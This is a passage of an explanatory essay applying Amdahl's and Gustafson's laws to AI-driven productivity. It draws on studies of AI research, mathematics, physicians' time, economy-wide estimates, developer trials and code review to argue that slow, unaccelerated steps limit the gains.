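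Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

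Better choice of experiments matters for Amdahl's law because it shortens the step that the law treats as fixed. Suppose experiments take 60 percent of a research project's time. If the experiments stay the same, infinitely fast coding and analysis could make the project at most 1.67 times faster. If researchers can also learn the same amount with 2.3 times less experimental time, the maximum speedup rises to 3.8 times. It would keep rising if AI kept getting better at choosing experiments. AI's efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

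The gain is real but narrower than that trend suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing each model had used, and found that the scores had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI has therefore become much quicker at reaching results that experts can reach, while its ability to go beyond those results has grown more slowly. The problems also gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to check, whereas a researcher deciding whether to commit thousands of chips to a month-long training run gets far fewer chances to learn from a mistake.

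The experiments ran one after another, so a factor of 2.3 means finishing in less than half the time on the same chip. A company could not get the same benefit by buying 2.3 times as many chips. It could run more experiments at once, but each round would still have to wait for the results of the last. Choosing experiments better shortens the critical path, which a larger swarm often cannot do.

There is also some evidence on research progress as a whole. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone probably made that work about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic says Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research by August. If f were the other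 74 percent, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of at most 1.35.

The most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, so the unaccelerated share is well below 74 percent. A shift of researchers' time to the slow tasks could also explain it, because the ceiling would then be 1.8 at σ = 0.5. However, METR's finding covers well-defined tasks, and the vaguer parts of research may have sped up less.

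### Mathematics and laboratory science

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the conditions of Gustafson's law. Almost all of the work is thinking, and a computer can check a formal proof without an experiment. Patel says AI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, and that its hundreds of other results include problems that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades. An AI company that wants to attempt another hundred conjectures needs more computing but hardly any more slow work.

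For this reason, Jones expects the speedup to differ between fields. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but might bring only modest gains in drug development or particle physics, which depend heavily on experiments. The table applies his formula to four values of f, which here is a share of research cost. The fields are only illustrations, because nobody has measured these shares well.

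| f and a field it might describe | AI 100 times cheaper, σ = 0 | AI 100 times cheaper, σ = 0.5 | AI free, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, pure mathematics | 34 | 72 | 2,500 |
| 20%, software design | 4.8 | 13 | 25 |
| 50%, AI research | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 80%, drug development | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Free AI is 35 times better than AI at a hundredth of the old cost in the top row, but hardly better in the bottom row. A laboratory scientist might therefore notice little difference between two generations of AI that seem very different to a mathematician.

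The right value of f for mathematics depends on what mathematicians want from the field. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. They can both be right, because they have different aims in mind. If the aim is proofs, people may be needed for 2 percent of the work or less. If the aim is for people to understand the mathematics, somebody has to read the proofs and work out why they matter. If that takes 20 percent of the original cost, AI that is a hundred times cheaper speeds up the field 13-fold instead of 72-fold.

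Patel thinks AI research will follow mathematics, and may even gain more from the same abilities. Companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works and don't need a beautiful theory of why, so AI that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could be very valuable to them. He is probably right that human understanding is less of a bottleneck in AI research than in mathematics. But checking a training method means training a model, which uses chips that other experiments could have used, while checking a proof takes few resources. So AI research belongs somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science, and closer to mathematics when small experiments reliably predict what happens at full scale.

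For laboratory science, choosing experiments well could matter more than speeding up everything else. If f is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, free AI for all the other work makes progress 1.6 times as fast. A laboratory that learned as much from 2.3 times fewer experiments, and saved nothing on the rest of its work, would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Biologists may not gain that much, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and cell culture experiments can take weeks. But avoiding an experiment is also worth more when experiments are slow.

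## Measured shares and speedups in jobs, firms and national accounts

Estimating f for a real job requires choosing whether to measure it as a share of working time, cost or the critical path. These three measures can give very different ceilings on speedup for the same job and the same AI.

### How doctors spend their time

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), observers watched 57 American doctors at work for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27 percent of the office day face to face with patients and 49 percent on electronic records and desk work.

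Suppose AI did all the records and desk work instantly. Measured by working time, the share of work that AI doesn't speed up, f, is 0.51, so a doctor could see at most 1.96 times as many patients. If doctors' pay is 40 percent of a practice's costs, records and desk work account for about 20 percent of costs, so f measured by cost is 0.8 and the ceiling falls to 1.25. The patient may gain even less, because notes that the doctor writes after a visit aren't on the patient's critical path. For the patient, f is therefore close to 1 unless the doctor uses the spare time to see more people and the queue gets shorter. A GDP forecast needs the share of cost, and using the share of working time here would overstate the ceiling by more than half.

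Time studies also record how long people spend on a task, which may be longer than the task needs. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, doctors spent nearly six hours on electronic records for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, some of it outside clinic hours. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, emergency doctors did about half an hour of computer work for every scheduled hour, including an hour or two after each shift. Some of this work probably comes from billing rules and awkward software, so a hospital that dropped half its forms would get part of the gain without AI.

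The 27 percent of time that doctors spend with patients could also shrink. If AI took over everything else, the ceiling on the speedup would be 1/0.27, or 3.7. If software also took each patient's history in advance and shortened the conversation by a fifth, the ceiling would rise to 4.6. Doctors might instead choose to talk to each patient for longer, in which case they would see fewer extra patients but probably give better care.

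### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

For a whole economy, economists usually estimate f from lists of tasks. Daron Acemoglu did so in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates his calculation and gives three of the original inputs: AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, it would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each, and labour made up 57 percent of the total cost. Acemoglu also assumed that firms would find only 23 percent of the affected tasks worth automating within ten years, a figure he took from research on computer vision.

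Multiplying the four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu's published maximum of 0.66 percent implies a slightly lower labour share of about 53 percent.

This calculation's estimate was low mainly because the tasks that firms automate make up only 2.6 percent of all costs (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57). The other 97.4 percent is f, so productivity would rise by only 2.7 percent even if AI did the automated tasks for free.

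Economists have since revised both the share and the saving. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. This cutoff is convenient but crude, because a job at 49 percent counts as unexposed. The 27 percent saving came from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers, and Merali tried to replace it with a figure that allows for better models.

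### An experiment with 13 models

Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, after a screening test that rejected about 90 percent of applicants. Their tasks were typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, and took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned the participants to work alone or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7.

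Participants with AI earned 81 percent more basic pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. The gains were much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that needed other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. However, participants had only a chat window, and current agents can operate such software.

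Better models made people faster but did not improve the quality of their work. On the analysis and writing tasks, the best models scored above 6 on their own, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People using AI scored about 4.3 whether their model was strong or weak, so they apparently made the best drafts worse. The trend is rough because the 500 people were spread over many models, but the gap of nearly two grades between the best models alone and people using AI is large. A person who edits an AI's work can therefore limit its quality as well as its speed.

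Merali then projected the yearly improvement five years ahead, when people would be 2.75 times as productive with AI as without it. He also dropped Acemoglu's 23 percent factor, because running AI costs so little compared with wages. He multiplied 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175 percent productivity gain and a 57 percent labour share, and got a gain of 20 percent over ten years.

That result is too high for Amdahl's law, because someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive saves 64 percent of the time, not 175 percent. The affected tasks make up 11.3 percent of all costs, so even free AI could raise productivity by only 12.8 percent:

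| Share of affected tasks that firms automate | Labour saved on each | Productivity gain under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 27% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 64% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.8% |

Merali's 20 percent is what Gustafson's approach would give, because it values all the extra work at its old price. With constant spending shares (σ = 1), the gain would be 12 percent. The table also shows that the two economists disagree more about how many tasks firms will find worth automating than about how good AI is. Automating all the tasks instead of 23 percent of them raises the gain more than fourfold, while the larger saving raises it about 2.4-fold.

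### Programmers with and without AI

Software is a useful test because most programmers already use AI, so slow adoption can't explain a small gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found, in early trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, that developers completed about 26 percent more tasks when they had an AI that suggested code as they typed.

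METR found that AI slowed down experienced developers working on projects they knew well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list a total of 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI than on the others. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

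Those developers used tools from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten developers returning from the first trial (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the newcomers (15 percent less to 9 percent more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on the tasks where developers expected AI to save the most time.

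METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial measured. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks with the largest speedups.

Even a correct measurement of speed can overstate the value of the work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for extra work that it makes easy, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't very important and would once have taken too long. Gustafson's speedup is based on how long all of this month's work would have taken without AI, so it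 counts the full time the dashboard would have needed. Epoch AI likewise warns that some AI-written code would have been too expensive to write by hand.

Estimates based on work records have the same problem. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer without AI would have needed for tasks that seven METR staff did with Claude Code. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Yet METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly the first trial's developers had misjudged their own speed.

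### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra work through the later stages of software development. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, up to agents that work without supervision:

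| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

These figures give an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and people's effort at the next. Most other estimates of σ come from older kinds of capital, so this is some of the best evidence that σ is low for AI. The elasticity may rise as companies reorganise their work.

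If everything after the commit is treated as one stage and people's effort there is held constant, the figures for commits and releases roughly imply an f of 0.43 at σ = 0.25. Unlimited commits would then raise releases by only about 33 percent, barely more than the 30 percent that developers have already gained. Writing code faster would hardly help unless review and testing sped up too. Release counts may understate the gain, though, since each release can contain more improvements than before.

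Users also limit the speedup. Demirer and his co-authors also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to measure what happened. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. After allowing for company-wide changes, the paper attributes a factor of 1.46 to developers' own use of AI. Because the company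 paid for unlimited AI, the paper regards its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Developers used the faster tools to take on more work. They produced about twice as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also worked about one more day a month. Throughput rose, but review, one part of latency, took about 12 percent longer once a developer had adopted AI.

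The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had twice as many to check. The company relied on software to do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that software reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Yet developers did not have to undo changes more often than before.

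In Amdahl's terms, the company reduced f by moving much of the review from people to AI. This may not work everywhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams. The developers' review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than their individual output. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that in the 2025 DORA survey of software organisations, organisations using AI delivered more software but less reliably, although the survey can't show that AI was the cause.

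### Productivity and adoption in late 2026

US output per hour rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau's first estimate was 2.1 percent (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak period to about its long-run average. ChatGPT appeared nearly halfway through the period since the end of 2019.

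Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter. Reuters suggests that this increase could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month despite strong economic growth, but notes that quarterly figures are volatile.

Slow adoption is enough to explain why AI has had no obvious effect on these figures. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of US businesses use AI. Many of them use it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using AI for 1.4 percent of all their work in mid-2026. If labour earns 60 percent of income, that is 0.84 percent of all costs. Making this work 1.35 to 2.2 times as productive, the range in their scenarios, would raise national productivity by 0.2 to 0.5 percent in total, which is comparable to the November-to-December revision of 0.3 points.

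The low level of use also limits how much growth statisticians could be missing. Price indexes may miss cheaper or better AI services, and people may get free help that never enters GDP. But the official figures could have missed 1 percent of national output only if the work people now do with AI were worth more than twice what the figures record. Measurement errors could be larger in software, where people use AI much more. However, counts of releases and app use don't depend on price indexes, and they still show modest gains.

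### Frey's verification tax

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) thinks the gains will stay small even as adoption spreads, because people have to check what AI produces. He calls this checking a "verification tax". A spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake, but it doesn't invent arithmetic, whereas AI can produce plausible errors. Checking its output therefore takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, filed a court motion with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did.

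Checking time can be added to Amdahl's law. If v is the time spent checking, as a fraction of the original time, then

Speedup = 1 / (f + v + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose drafting takes 80 percent of the time on a court filing, and AI drafts 100 times faster. If the lawyer doesn't check the draft, she finishes the filing 4.8 times faster. If checking takes 30 percent of the filing's original time, the speedup falls to 2.0. If it takes more than about 79 percent, she would be quicker without AI.

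Frey supports his case with METR's first trial and with a study in which AI made customer-support workers about 14 percent more productive, mostly by helping novices. He argues that support work gained because its answers are easy to check. He also cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. By that measure, labour productivity grew only 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025.

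The 0.2 percent figure is a good reason not to credit AI with the headline growth rate, but it is weak evidence about verification because few people were using AI for much of their work. METR's first trial is also out of date. METR's later results point towards a speedup, and the developers in the first trial were working on large projects with unusually strict standards, where AI could help least.

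The stronger reply to Frey is that AI can do some of the checking too. Frey treats verification as work for people, but the company that He and colleagues studied handed much of it to software without undoing more changes. This evidence is limited, because code that stays in place can still be hard to maintain or contain undiscovered errors. But it shows that v can fall as AI improves, just as f can. Programmers can also run tests that catch many mistakes within minutes. A lawyer can use software to confirm that a cited case exists, but may not learn whether the argument is sound until a judge rules on it. Frey is therefore more likely to be right about law and medicine than about software. In those two fields, slow checking could hold back productivity long after most firms have adopted AI.
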